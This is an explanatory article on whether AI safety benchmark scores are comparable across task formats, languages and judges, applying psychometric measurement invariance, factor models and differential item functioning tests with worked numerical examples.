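# Whether safety benchmarks measure the same construct across task formats and languages

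## What a safety benchmark score is and what it is meant to measure

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts with a scoring rule. Researchers use it to test how a language model responds to requests for help with something harmful, such as writing a phishing email or making a nerve agent. The score is usually the share of harmful prompts on which the model complied, or the share on which it did not.

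Model developers publish safety benchmark scores in system cards, the documents they release alongside a new model. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), the scores also shape pre-deployment evaluations and procurement guidelines. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), one of whom wanted safety benchmarks to be used to hold companies to account from outside and perhaps to help put regulation into practice. However, the interviewees in industry described internal safety evaluations that did not use published benchmarks.

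Most of these uses involve comparison. A reader compares two models, or one model's results in English and Hindi, and takes the lower failure rate as a sign of greater safety. This assumes that the test measures the same property in the same way each time. In psychometrics, the discipline behind school exams and personality tests, this assumption is called measurement invariance. It can be false without any sign in the scores.

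### From one request to a rate

Take a single prompt that asks for an email to trick a bank's customer into giving up her password. The model produces a response, which might be the email, a refusal, or something in between, such as a lecture on phishing with a sample email inside it. The response then goes to a judge: the person, rule or model that decides whether it counts as unsafe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J(R; P), which takes a response R and the prompt P behind it and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these verdicts over n prompts:

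ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

The word "attack" comes from red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weak points. The term covers plain harmful requests as well as jailbreaks, which reword or disguise a request to get past a model's refusals.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 prompts and the judge returns 1 for 30 of them. The attack success rate (ASR) is 30/200, or 15%, and the safe rate is 1 minus the ASR, or 85%. If the prompts are a random sample of some larger set, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

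Scoring a response as 1 or 0 also involves choices. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford, has two language models grade each response to a harmful prompt on a five-point scale, then averages their grades. When Stewart and colleagues converted those averages to passes and failures, they counted a response as a pass only if both judges had given it the best grade. A response therefore failed if one judge gave it the best grade and the other gave it the second best. If 12 of the 30 failures in the example above had those grades, a looser cutoff that passed them would lower the ASR from 15% to 9% with no change in the model.

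Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes the safe rate as the "harmless response rate". Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 94.67% for the model without a system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) and 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, which has one. As ASRs these are 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold difference in failures for the same underlying model. Some of the failures also depend on strict grading. In one scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to inject more safely. Anthropic, which describes its grading as deliberately conservative, flagged many responses of this sort even where they discouraged drug use, though a nurse at a needle exchange might well have passed them.

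### Items, constructs and latent variables

Each test prompt with a verdict of safe or unsafe is an item. How a model handles one particular phishing request matters mainly as evidence of the property that the items are meant to reveal, which is called the construct. For safety benchmarks, a natural candidate is a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so the safe rate of 85% is at first only a tally. Stewart and colleagues divide the step from tally to measurement into data, a claim and a warrant. The data are the passes and failures. The claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant is what justifies inferring the claim from the data, and here it has to be that one tendency drives the responses. If several different things drive them, the score measures a blend of those things.

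A latent variable, written θ (theta), is the statistical counterpart of the construct. An analyst estimates it from which models passed which items, and a higher θ means a safer model. Unlike the safe rate, θ can account for how difficult the items were. Two models that each pass 85 items out of 100 have the same safe rate, but if one was given requests that were much harder to handle safely, it should get the higher θ. Estimating θ cannot by itself show whether it captures the construct.

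Chouldechova and colleagues make a related distinction between an estimate and what it estimates. On their account, an ASR estimates the probability that an attack drawn from a specified range succeeds by an ideal standard, such as an expert's careful ruling on whether the response broke company policy. The judge only approximates that standard. They argue that studies often don't clearly define what they are estimating and move too quickly from a word like "safety" to a set of prompts, a judge and a table of ASRs.

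### What can change while the harmful content stays the same

The phishing email can reach a model in many ways, and four of them matter for comparing scores.

Task framing is what the prompt asks the model to do. A prompt can ask the model to write a phishing email, or it can supply one and ask the model to summarize it, translate it, classify it as fraudulent or genuine, or write code that sends it to a thousand addresses. Response format is the form of the answer, which may be free text or a choice of the best reply from four options. Language is the language the test is written in. It is separate from translation as a task, since a test in English can ask for a translation into Spanish, and a test in Hindi can consist entirely of direct questions. The judge that scores the answer may be a human rater, a search for certain phrases, or another language model.

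Published scores often combine results across some of these conditions. Anthropic's 94.67% score covers prompts in seven languages and 16 policy areas. For its multi-turn tests, in which a simulated user tries to steer a longer conversation toward harm, the company writes a separate grading rubric for each area and warns that scores "should not be compared across categories". Its newest multi-turn tests, on covert influence campaigns, also vary the task framing by presenting some of the harmful work as ordinary jobs such as debugging code, classifying posts or editing copy.

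### One gap and three explanations

Suppose that a model answers 10% of harmful questions but translates 60% of harmful texts. The obvious reading is that the model is less safe as a translator because its tendency to refuse is weaker when someone gives it a text to translate than when someone asks it a question. Psychometricians call this kind of real difference in θ "impact."

But the translation test may be easier to fail. Its builders may have taken the questions from flagrant requests and the texts to translate from milder, more ambiguous material. A model would then comply with more of the translation items even if its tendency to refuse had not changed, and the extra 50 points would come from the difference in items.

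Or translating the text may not be a failure, since the user already has it and may be a content moderator, journalist or police officer who needs to know what it says. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, took roughly this position. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes the rules as letting a model transform "restricted" content that a user supplies, including hazardous information. The ban on transformations applies to "prohibited" content, which means sexual content involving minors. A judge that marked every translation as a successful attack would count a model that followed these rules as unsafe. The argument does not cover every item, because a weapons manual in a language the user cannot read is of little use to him until someone translates it.

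We can't tell which explanation is right from the two percentages alone, because a lower θ in translation and a more demanding set of translation items would both produce 60%. Telling these two apart takes more data, such as results from many models and some items that work the same way under both framings. More data can't settle whether translation is a failure, because that depends on what one means by harm. The right fix also depends on the explanation. A developer who believes the first will retrain the model to be more careful with texts. If the second is right, the scores need adjusting before anyone compares them, and if the third is right, the judge needs a different rule.

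Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Even if both figures are accurate, a doctor would be wrong to prefer the new treatment because its figure is higher, since the two figures cover different lengths of time.

### Repeatable scores that measure the wrong thing

Doubts about whether translation is a failure concern construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score gives evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. Construct validity differs from reliability, which is how closely repeated measurements agree.

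A score can be highly reliable and have no validity. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a benchmark that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two judges would agree on every case, but the result would have nothing to do with safety. A more realistic example is a judge that recognizes refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot help". It would mark every refusal in Korean as compliance, and would do so the same way on every run.

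A quarter of the 400 prompts in HarmBench, one of the prompt sets within HELM Safety, ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues argue that whether a model does so depends mostly on what it memorized in training. A model that never learned a song's lyrics will always pass a prompt that asks for them, so passing is poor evidence that the model is disposed to refuse.

One of Li and colleagues' interviewees called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity". Even reliability is hard to achieve for safety. Another interviewee, who had built a mental health benchmark, said that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm within their own field, and that his expert annotators needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labeling.

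Most jailbreaking studies treat safety as the refusal of harmful prompts, but Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question this. A model that refused everything would have an ASR of 0% and be useless. Anthropic therefore also reports the share of harmless but sensitive requests that the model declines. For Claude Fable 5.1, that share was 0% without a system prompt and 0.34% on claude.ai, where harmful responses were far less common.

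### How often benchmarks define what they measure

Designers can hardly show that a benchmark measures the right thing until they have defined it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 of them (38%) based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. The other 131 may still define harm in their designers' own words. In that case, two benchmarks can both report an attack success rate (ASR) while defining harm differently, with no common standard for reconciling the definitions.

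In the same review, 79% of the 210 benchmarks used pass or fail rates as their main or only measure, and 68% relied on isolated single-turn exchanges. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. They call the score a proxy of a proxy, because designers first replace safety with a set of prompts and then replace the model's behavior on those prompts with a number. A fall in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily mean that users' exposure to harm has halved, because how the scale relates to real-world outcomes is unknown.

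Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Alignment was the subject of 8.1% of them. Definitions were more common here, at 78.2%, but the standard was also lower, because any definition counted. Of these definitions, 47.8% were contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example of a target on which people do not agree. About 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition.

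Of the articles, 53.4% presented some evidence that their benchmark had construct validity. The review's percentages are not fully reliable, because when a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement beyond chance was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the shortcomings are too common for this to matter much. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so for most of them a reader cannot tell whether a difference between two models on the same test is larger than chance would produce.

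## Measurement invariance and the multigroup factor model

A significance test can show that a gap between two safe rates is too large to attribute to chance, but not whether the gap comes from the models or from the benchmark. To separate these sources, we first need to define what it means for a benchmark to work the same way in two task formats or languages.

### The definition

The standard definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to a 1989 paper by Gideon Mellenbergh on biased test items. With x for a score, θ for the latent variable and g for the group, it reads:

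F(x | θ, g) = F(x | θ)

F is the distribution of the score, meaning how likely each possible value is, and the vertical bar means "given". Invariance requires models with the same θ to have the same score distribution in every group, so once a model's θ is known, knowing who built it doesn't help predict its score. The spread must match as well as the average. If one developer's models always scored 0.80 and another's, at the same θ, ranged from 0.60 to 1.00, invariance would fail even if both averaged 0.80.

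The definition doesn't require the groups to have the same θ. One developer's models may be much safer than another's and score much higher on a perfectly invariant test. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, warn against confusing invariance, which makes scores comparable, with equality of scores.

Meredith found a failure of invariance when he analyzed 12 cognitive tests that 86 women and 71 men had taken at about age 53. A model with three underlying abilities fitted well only if he let men and women of equal ability score differently on particular tests. One was a test of general information, on which he attributed the difference to the men's greater education. Similarly, if a developer trained its models on prompts very like a benchmark's own, those models could pass more items than their general tendency to refuse harmful requests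 would predict.

### The factor model and four levels of invariance

Factor analysis turns the definition into something an analyst can test. For a single score, the model is:

x = ν + λθ + ε

Here x might be a model's safe rate on 20 phishing prompts. The intercept ν is the expected score when θ is zero, and the loading λ is how much the expected score rises when θ increases by one. The residual ε covers everything else that affects the model's score on these prompts, including chance. A benchmark yields several such scores, which all depend on the same θ but each have their own intercept and loading.

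In the multigroup version, which Karl Jöreskog introduced in 1971 and Dag Sörbom extended to group averages in 1974, every group can have its own ν and λ. Since the residuals average out to zero,

average score in group g = ν_g + λ_g × (average θ in group g)

A group can therefore have a low average because its models are less safe or because its intercept or loading is different. Analysts test this by requiring progressively more parameters to be equal across groups. The names for the resulting levels of invariance have varied. Thissen shows in *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis* that some authors have used "strong" invariance to mean equal loadings, and others to mean equal loadings and intercepts. Usage has since converged on configural, metric, scalar and strict.

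Configural invariance means that the same items depend on the same latent variables in every group, with loadings that have the same sign but can differ in size. If prompts about weapons and prompts about self-harm reflected one tendency in one developer's models and two unrelated tendencies in another's, the two developers' models would have no common θ to compare. Configural invariance alone does not justify numerical comparisons between groups.

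Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so a one-unit difference in θ changes the score by the same amount in each group. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, researchers can then compare covariances and unstandardized regression coefficients. For example, they could determine whether θ rises faster with model size at one company than at another, but not which company's models are safer on average, because the intercepts may differ.

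Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Models with the same θ then have the same expected score regardless of group, so an analyst can compare average θ across groups. Ranking developers by safety requires at least scalar invariance.

Strict invariance adds equal residual variances, and psychometricians disagree about whether it is necessary. *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems*, which compares two questionnaires, explains that most studies skip it because residual variance does not affect the interpretation of differences in average θ. Wu, Li and Zumbo nevertheless call strict invariance a necessary condition for comparing constructs, and Meredith considered it essential for the practical user of tests. He was concerned with selection, where unequal residual variances give equally qualified people different chances of being chosen.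 The same problem arises with safety scores if a buyer accepts any model with a safe rate above 95%. Of two models with an expected rate of 93%, the one with noisier scores is more likely to be accepted.

### Two models and two tasks

Suppose model A has θ = 0 and model B has θ = 1, so B is safer. Both models answer direct questions and translate. Each model's θ is the same in both tasks, and only the measurement changes.

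| Test | ν | λ | Safe rate of A (θ = 0) | Safe rate of B (θ = 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Translation, same loading | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Translation, higher loading | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If translation has the same loading as direct questions but a different intercept, metric invariance holds and scalar invariance fails. The 0.10 gap between models A and B then reflects the same difference in safety on both tasks, but scores can't be compared across tasks. For example, B scores 0.50 on translation and A scores 0.80 on direct questions, even though B is the safer model.

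With the higher loading, the gaps between A and B are no longer comparable across tasks either. B's lead on translation triples to 0.30 because scores on the translation items change more per unit of θ, but the difference in θ is still one unit. B's developer might wrongly conclude that its safety training had worked especially well for translation. The ranking within each task is still correct because the same intercept and loading apply to both.

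That protection goes when the intercept depends on the developer. Suppose the translation test has ν = 0.60 for the developer of A, perhaps because it trained its models on similar prompts, and ν = 0.40 for the developer of B, with λ = 0.10 for both. A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. The less safe model is now ten points ahead. When the loadings are equal, the expected difference in scores is

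(ν_A − ν_B) + λ(θ_A − θ_B) = 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10

so a ranking reverses whenever the difference in intercepts favors the less safe model by more than λ times the difference in θ.

The example gives the values of θ, but a real analyst sees only the scores, and translation rates of 0.40 and 0.50 are equally consistent with another explanation. If the intercept were 0.80, as it is for direct questions, θ = −4 for A and θ = −3 for B would produce the same rates, and both models would be much less safe when translating than when answering direct questions. To choose between these explanations, the analyst needs several items and must assume that some of them have the same intercept in both tasks.

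### How analysts compare the levels

The usual procedure is to fit the configural model, then refit it with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts as well, and sometimes with equal residual variances too. Each model is a restricted version of the one before (the models are "nested"), so it cannot fit better, and researchers check how much worse it fits.

The chi-square statistic grows with the mismatch between the averages and covariances that the model implies and those in the data. If the added constraints are true, chi-square should rise by roughly the number of constraints. With a large sample, however, the chi-square difference test will reject constraints that are only slightly wrong. Many analysts therefore look at the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0, for a model no better than assuming the items are unrelated, to 1. By the usual rule, which *Plausible but Not Valid*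 (2026) attributes to Cheung and Rensvold, a fall in CFI of more than 0.01 counts as evidence against the more constrained model. Some studies are more lenient, such as *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale*, which had 543 respondents and allowed a fall of 0.02.

A complete sequence appears in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), which used language models to simulate answers to a questionnaire and tested invariance between simulated men and women:

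| Model | Chi-square (degrees of freedom) | Rise in chi-square | CFI | Fall in CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1114.49 (520) | | .954 | |
| Metric | 1151.36 (539) | 36.87 for 19 constraints | .953 | .001 |
| Scalar | 1423.97 (558) | 272.61 for 19 constraints | .932 | .021 |
| Strict | 1455.27 (583) | 31.30 for 25 constraints | .931 | .001 |

The two criteria give different results for equal loadings. The chi-square test rejects metric invariance, because a rise of at least 36.87 for 19 constraints would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but the CFI barely changes. Both criteria reject equal intercepts, where the CFI falls by .021, more than even the lenient cutoff allows. The small change at the strict step does not offset this, because it is measured from a model that already fits worse. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* describes the evidence for scalar invariance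 as limited but still counts its hypothesis as supported. By the usual standard, the data do not justify comparing the average scores of the simulated men and women.

The cutoffs are also of limited use for safety scores, because a fall in CFI measures how much worse a model fits and gives little indication of how many points non-invariance shifts the safe rate. In the example with two developers, the result depended on whether an intercept difference of 0.20 exceeded λ times the difference in θ. Leitgöb and colleagues point to simulation studies as a way to work out how much non-invariance a particular comparison can tolerate.

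### Personality tests given to language models

Invariance can fail badly when language models take personality tests written for humans. These tests usually word some items in each direction, so that a neurotic person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item inventory to 56 language models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Average responses to the two kinds of neuroticism item had a correlation of −0.82 among the people but +0.68 among the models, so models that agreed more with the worrying items also tended to agree more with the calm ones. The other four traits showed the same reversal.

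Meyer and colleagues explain this with a response bias, a habit of favoring one end of the scale whatever the item says. The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions while the bias pushes them in the same direction, so the covariance between the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. It is positive when respondents differ more in bias than in the trait. By this calculation, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Proprietary models showed less bias than open ones, but more than the average person.

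This was not a formal test of invariance, but the positive correlations suggest that the two kinds of item load in the same direction for the models. Configural invariance requires corresponding loadings to have the same sign in both groups. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats this kind of collapse as a strong sign that even this lowest level of invariance may fail. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) report that an item about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness in a human sample and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in the human answers and about 6% in GPT-4's.

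Safety benchmarks made up only of harmful prompts have a similar weakness, because refusing is always the safe answer. Harmless requests that a model should answer can serve the same purpose as the reverse-worded items. Without them, consistency across prompts is weak evidence of a common construct. In Meyer and colleagues' data, the models' answers looked very consistent on instruments with nearly all items worded one way, with reliability coefficients of 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero.

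### Why safe-or-unsafe items need thresholds

The linear model works tolerably for averages over many prompts, but it fits a single prompt badly because the score can only be 1 or 0. With ν = 0.80 and λ = 0.10, a model with θ = 3 would have an expected safe rate of 1.10, above the maximum of 1. The residual variance also depends on θ, even if the test is working perfectly. If a model handles a prompt safely with probability p, the variance of the verdict is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at p = 0.80 and 0.09 at p = 0.90.

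Meredith's solution, which builds on work by Frederic Lord, is to imagine a continuous response behind each verdict. For a safety item, this would be how strongly the model leans toward handling the prompt safely. The continuous response follows the factor model, and the verdict is "safe" if it reaches a threshold, τ. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the intercept of the hidden response is set at zero,

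P(safe | θ) = Φ(λθ − τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A prompt with a higher threshold is harder to handle safely. The threshold takes over the role of the intercept, and the test for scalar invariance becomes a test of equal loadings and equal thresholds. Meredith adds that the same curve holds in every group only if the hidden responses meet the strict standard, since a larger residual variance flattens the curve. Item response theory usually replaces Φ with a logistic curve of nearly the same shape, and analyses of differential item functioning (DIF) compare such curves one item at a time.

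When thresholds differ, items with the same loading can show different gaps in safe rates. With τ = −0.84 and λ = 0.44, a direct question has the safe rates from the earlier example, 0.80 and 0.90. If translation raises τ to 0.25 without changing the loading, the safe rates become 0.40 and about 0.57. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.17 because the curve is steeper in the middle than near the top. If both items had a gap of 0.10 at these two levels, the translation item would have a lower loading. The linear version of the example is a simplification, and it is least reliable on benchmarks where most models have safe rates close to 100%.

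### Partial and approximate invariance

Full scalar invariance often fails, especially across many countries or languages. Researchers can still compare θ under partial invariance, which lets the parameters of some items differ and keeps the rest equal. *Gendered patterns in the associations between in-school physical activity, classroom peer ecology*, a study of primary school students, found equal loadings for girls and boys but unequal intercepts. With the intercepts of two items free to differ, the changes in fit were within the usual limits, but the chi-square test was still significant. The study needed to compare only associations, so it used the metric model.

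Suppose a test has ten prompts in English and Hindi, and poor translation lowers the intercepts of two Hindi prompts by 0.30. The average safe rate in Hindi falls by 0.06 with no change in θ. If the analyst frees those two intercepts, θ can be compared using the other eight prompts, and it will be the same in both languages. This works only if those eight prompts are invariant. If the eight had shifted and the two had not, an analyst who freed the two would mistake the shift for a difference in safety. Partial invariance does not help if every item shifts together, as when a judge fails all translations, because no unaffected items remain to serve as anchors.

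Approximate invariance does not require parameters to be exactly equal across groups. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a Bayesian method that allows every parameter to differ slightly between groups but keeps the differences close to zero. Another method, called alignment, assumes that most parameters are about equal and a few differ substantially. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, Christian Welzel goes further and rejects strict invariance requirements for comparisons between countries. By another researcher's analysis, only the part about being pro-choice in his index of "emancipative values" is invariant across countries.

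Some remaining differences seem tolerable if they are small compared with the gap of interest and do not all point in the same direction. For example, ten intercept differences of 0.03 largely cancel if half are positive and half negative, but they lower the safe rate by three percentage points if all ten are negative.

### Groups of models and conditions of testing

Meredith's groups differ in an attribute of the test taker, such as sex. A model's developer is also such an attribute, since each model has only one and comparing two developers means comparing different models. Task framing and language are conditions of testing, because the same model can answer a direct question and translate a text, in English and then in Hindi. The idea of invariance extends easily to conditions, but the statistics change.

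The closest human parallel is testing the same people repeatedly. *Parental psychological control and children's self-esteem* measured children at several points in time and allowed each indicator's errors to correlate across those points. Safety prompts need the same treatment because a model whose training included many examples about chlorine gas may be unusually safe on a chlorine prompt both when it answers a question and when it translates. An analyst can fit a single model with a separate θ for each task, test whether the loadings and thresholds match, and let the residuals of matching prompts correlate. Without those correlations, prompt-specific tendencies that a model shows in both tasks will make its two θs look more closely related than they are.

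Treating the conditions as independent groups also misstates the uncertainty. Suppose 20 models take both tests, their safe rates have a standard deviation of 0.10 on each, and the two sets of rates have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the average difference is

√[(0.10² + 0.10² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.10 × 0.10) / 20] ≈ 0.014

An analyst who assumed two separate groups of 20 models would leave out the correlation and get a standard error of 0.032. An average drop of 0.05 in translation would then be only 1.6 standard errors instead of the correct 3.5, so the analyst would probably dismiss a real difference as noise.

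When results are pooled, the error goes the other way and the standard error is too small. If the 20 models answer under three framings, and scores are equally correlated between each pair of framings, counting the 60 scores as 60 separate models gives a standard error of 0.013 for the overall average instead of 0.021. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided a similar mistake with repeated runs. He gave 25 models the same items 30 times, split the runs into halves of 15, and weighted each run by 1/15 so that every model counted once.

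Testing the same respondents under several conditions is easier with language models than with people. *Factor structure of mood over time frames and circumstances of measurement* calls for studies in which the same people fill in a mood questionnaire under two sets of instructions, and finds few earlier examples. People may remember their first answers, whereas a language model can start each test afresh, as Sühr and colleagues point out. A researcher can therefore give every model the same harmful content under every framing without carryover. Researchers can't use this design to compare developers, because they can't rerun one company's model as if another company had trained it.

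## Differential item functioning as a test of single prompts

Multigroup factor analysis tests the loadings or intercepts of a whole benchmark at once, so a failed test doesn't show which prompts caused the failure. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis tests each prompt separately. A prompt has DIF if models with the same θ have different chances of a safe verdict in different groups or conditions.

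Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis comes from educational testing, where analysts wanted to find and drop exam questions that were unfair to disadvantaged groups. Thissen reports a remark by another psychometrician, Michael Edwards, that item response theorists expect to find DIF while structural equation modelers hope not to find it.

### Comparing models that are equally safe

Suppose 80% of models handle a phishing prompt safely in English and 60% do so in Swahili. If the models are generally less safe in Swahili, we should expect a gap on this prompt too. That expected gap is called impact. Differential item functioning (DIF) is the gap that remains after the analyst matches the responses on θ. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, describe this matching as the need to "compare the comparable".

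Matching students on total score can change which items look suspicious. In *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs analyzes a 31-question math test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On question 8, 47.0% of the female students and 54.6% of the male students answered correctly, but among students with similar total scores the difference was small and not statistically significant. On question 12, the female students led by only 3.1 percentage points, but the difference among matched students was moderate and statistically significant. The male students had scored slightly higher overall, which explained part of their lead on question 8 and hid part of their disadvantage on question 12.

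### Two ways for a prompt's curve to differ

Item response theory (IRT) gives each prompt a curve that relates θ to the probability of a safe response. In the two-parameter logistic model, the curve is

P(safe | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

The difficulty b is the θ at which a safe response has even odds. The discrimination a sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Apart from a scaling constant, a does the job of the loading λ in the earlier threshold model, and the product ab does the job of the threshold τ. The one-parameter model fixes a at 1 for every prompt, so prompts differ only in difficulty:

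P(safe | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ − b)])

DIF is uniform if only the difficulty differs between languages. For example, a prompt might have a = 1.2 in both languages, but b = 0 in English and b = 0.8 in Swahili. The Swahili curve has the same S shape as the English one but lies further to the right, so it is lower at every θ. A model with θ = 0 has a 50% chance of a safe response in English and 28% in Swahili. At θ = 2, the chances are 92% and 81%. The gap in percentage points is smaller at θ = 2, but the gap in log-odds (the logarithm of the safe probability divided by the unsafe one) is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 at every θ.

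If the discrimination changes, DIF is non-uniform. If b is 0 in both languages but a is 1.5 in English and 0.6 in Swahili, the English curve is steeper and the two curves cross at θ = 0. At θ = −2, a model has a 5% chance of responding safely in English and 23% in Swahili, while at θ = 2 the chances are 95% and 77%. This could happen if the least safe models also understood Swahili poorly. They would sometimes fail to produce a usable phishing email, and the judge would count the failed response as safe. With equal numbers of models on each side of the crossing point, the average safe rates could be the same in both languages.

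### The Mantel-Haenszel test on one prompt

The Mantel-Haenszel test, which comes from medical statistics, needs no IRT model. The analyst sorts responses into bands by the test taker's score, a proxy for θ, then compares the two groups within each band and pools the results.

Suppose 20 models respond to one prompt in English and in Swahili. For each language, the analyst groups the models into bands by their safe rate on the other prompts in that language, and every model falls in the same band in both languages.

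| Band | English safe / unsafe | Swahili safe / unsafe | English safe × Swahili unsafe ÷ 20 | English unsafe × Swahili safe ÷ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low θ | 6 / 4 | 3 / 7 | 2.10 | 0.60 |
| High θ | 9 / 1 | 7 / 3 | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| Sum | | | 3.45 | 0.95 |

The common odds ratio is 3.45/0.95, or about 3.6. At the same θ, the odds of a safe response are about 3.6 times as high in English as in Swahili. The odds ratio is 3.5 in the low band and 3.9 in the high band, so there is little sign of non-uniform DIF.

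Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American testing organization, multiplies the natural logarithm of this ratio by −2.35 to get a value on its delta scale. Here delta is about −3.0, and the minus sign means that the prompt is harder to handle safely in Swahili. In *A general framework and an R package*, Magis, Béland and colleagues (2010) classify DIF as negligible if the absolute value of delta is at most 1, moderate if it is between 1 and 1.5, and large if it is higher. An odds ratio of about 1.9 is enough to count as large, and this prompt's ratio is well above that.

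Delta depends on a prompt's discrimination as well as on how far its difficulty has moved. If the discrimination, *a*, is the same in both languages, delta is −2.35 times *a* times the difference in difficulty, *b*, so the same shift produces a larger delta, in absolute value, on a prompt with a steeper curve. Kaptur and Zhang (2024), in *Evaluating Four Methods for Detecting Differential Item Functioning in Large-Scale Assessments*, raised the difficulty of simulated exam questions by 0.4 and got effects between 0.42 and 2.55 in size, depending on the question's discrimination and how easy it was to guess.

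Twenty models are also too few to be confident about a delta of −3.0. The Mantel-Haenszel chi-square compares the 15 safe responses in English with the 12.5 expected if language made no difference within the bands. It comes to 1.87, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 16. The full ETS rule also requires statistical significance, so the prompt would go into the negligible category. With 40 models and the same proportions, the result would be significant.

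The routine in AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.validity* (2026), part of a measurement library, skips that check. It flags every item with a delta beyond 1 and would flag this prompt, which risks many false alarms in small samples. By contrast, *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the ETS rule for large DIF often misses it even in large samples.

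A more basic problem is that the significance test assumes the 20 responses in each band come from 20 different test takers. They come from ten models, each tested in both languages, and the table doesn't record which models responded differently in the two languages. If five models were safe only in English and none only in Swahili, an exact test on the pairs gives a p-value of 0.06. If nine were safe only in English and four only in Swahili, the totals could be the same, but the p-value would be 0.27. The analyst therefore needs to keep the pairs together, for example with a regression that includes a term for each model.

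### Logistic regression and Lord's chi-square

Mantel-Haenszel is not designed to detect non-uniform DIF, as Rogers and Swaminathan (1993) point out in *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures*. If a prompt favors English in the high band and Swahili in the low band, the two effects can cancel when the analyst pools them. Logistic regression can pick up both kinds of DIF. Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, sets out three models for the log-odds of passing an item, where T is the test score and G is the group. In the running example, G would be 0 for English and 1 for Swahili:

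M0: β₀ + β₁T

M1: β₀ + β₁T + β₂G

M2: β₀ + β₁T + β₂G + β₃(T × G)

The analyst fits all three models to the verdicts on a single prompt. If M1 fits significantly better than M0, language matters even at the same score, which is evidence of uniform DIF. If M2 improves on M1, the effect of language depends on the score, and the DIF is non-uniform. For question 20 of the math test, Briggs found that adding the student's sex improved the chi-square measure of fit by 18.5, against the 3.84 needed for significance, while adding the interaction between sex and score improved it by only 0.002. The question was harder for female students than for male students with the same score, and the gap in log-odds was similar at all scores.

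Analysts can also compare M0 with M2 to test for any kind of DIF, but in Paek's simulations the separate tests were consistently better at finding it. Many analysts measure the effect size by the increase in R², which indicates how well the model predicts the responses, but there are no agreed cutoffs. Magis and colleagues describe one scale on which an increase of 0.10 is negligible and another on which it is large.

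Frederic Lord's chi-square test compares the IRT curves themselves. The analyst estimates a and b separately in each language, puts the two sets of estimates on a common scale, and checks whether they differ by more than sampling error would explain. For difficulty alone, with SE for the standard error, the statistic is

χ² = (b_English − b_Swahili)² / (SE_English² + SE_Swahili²)

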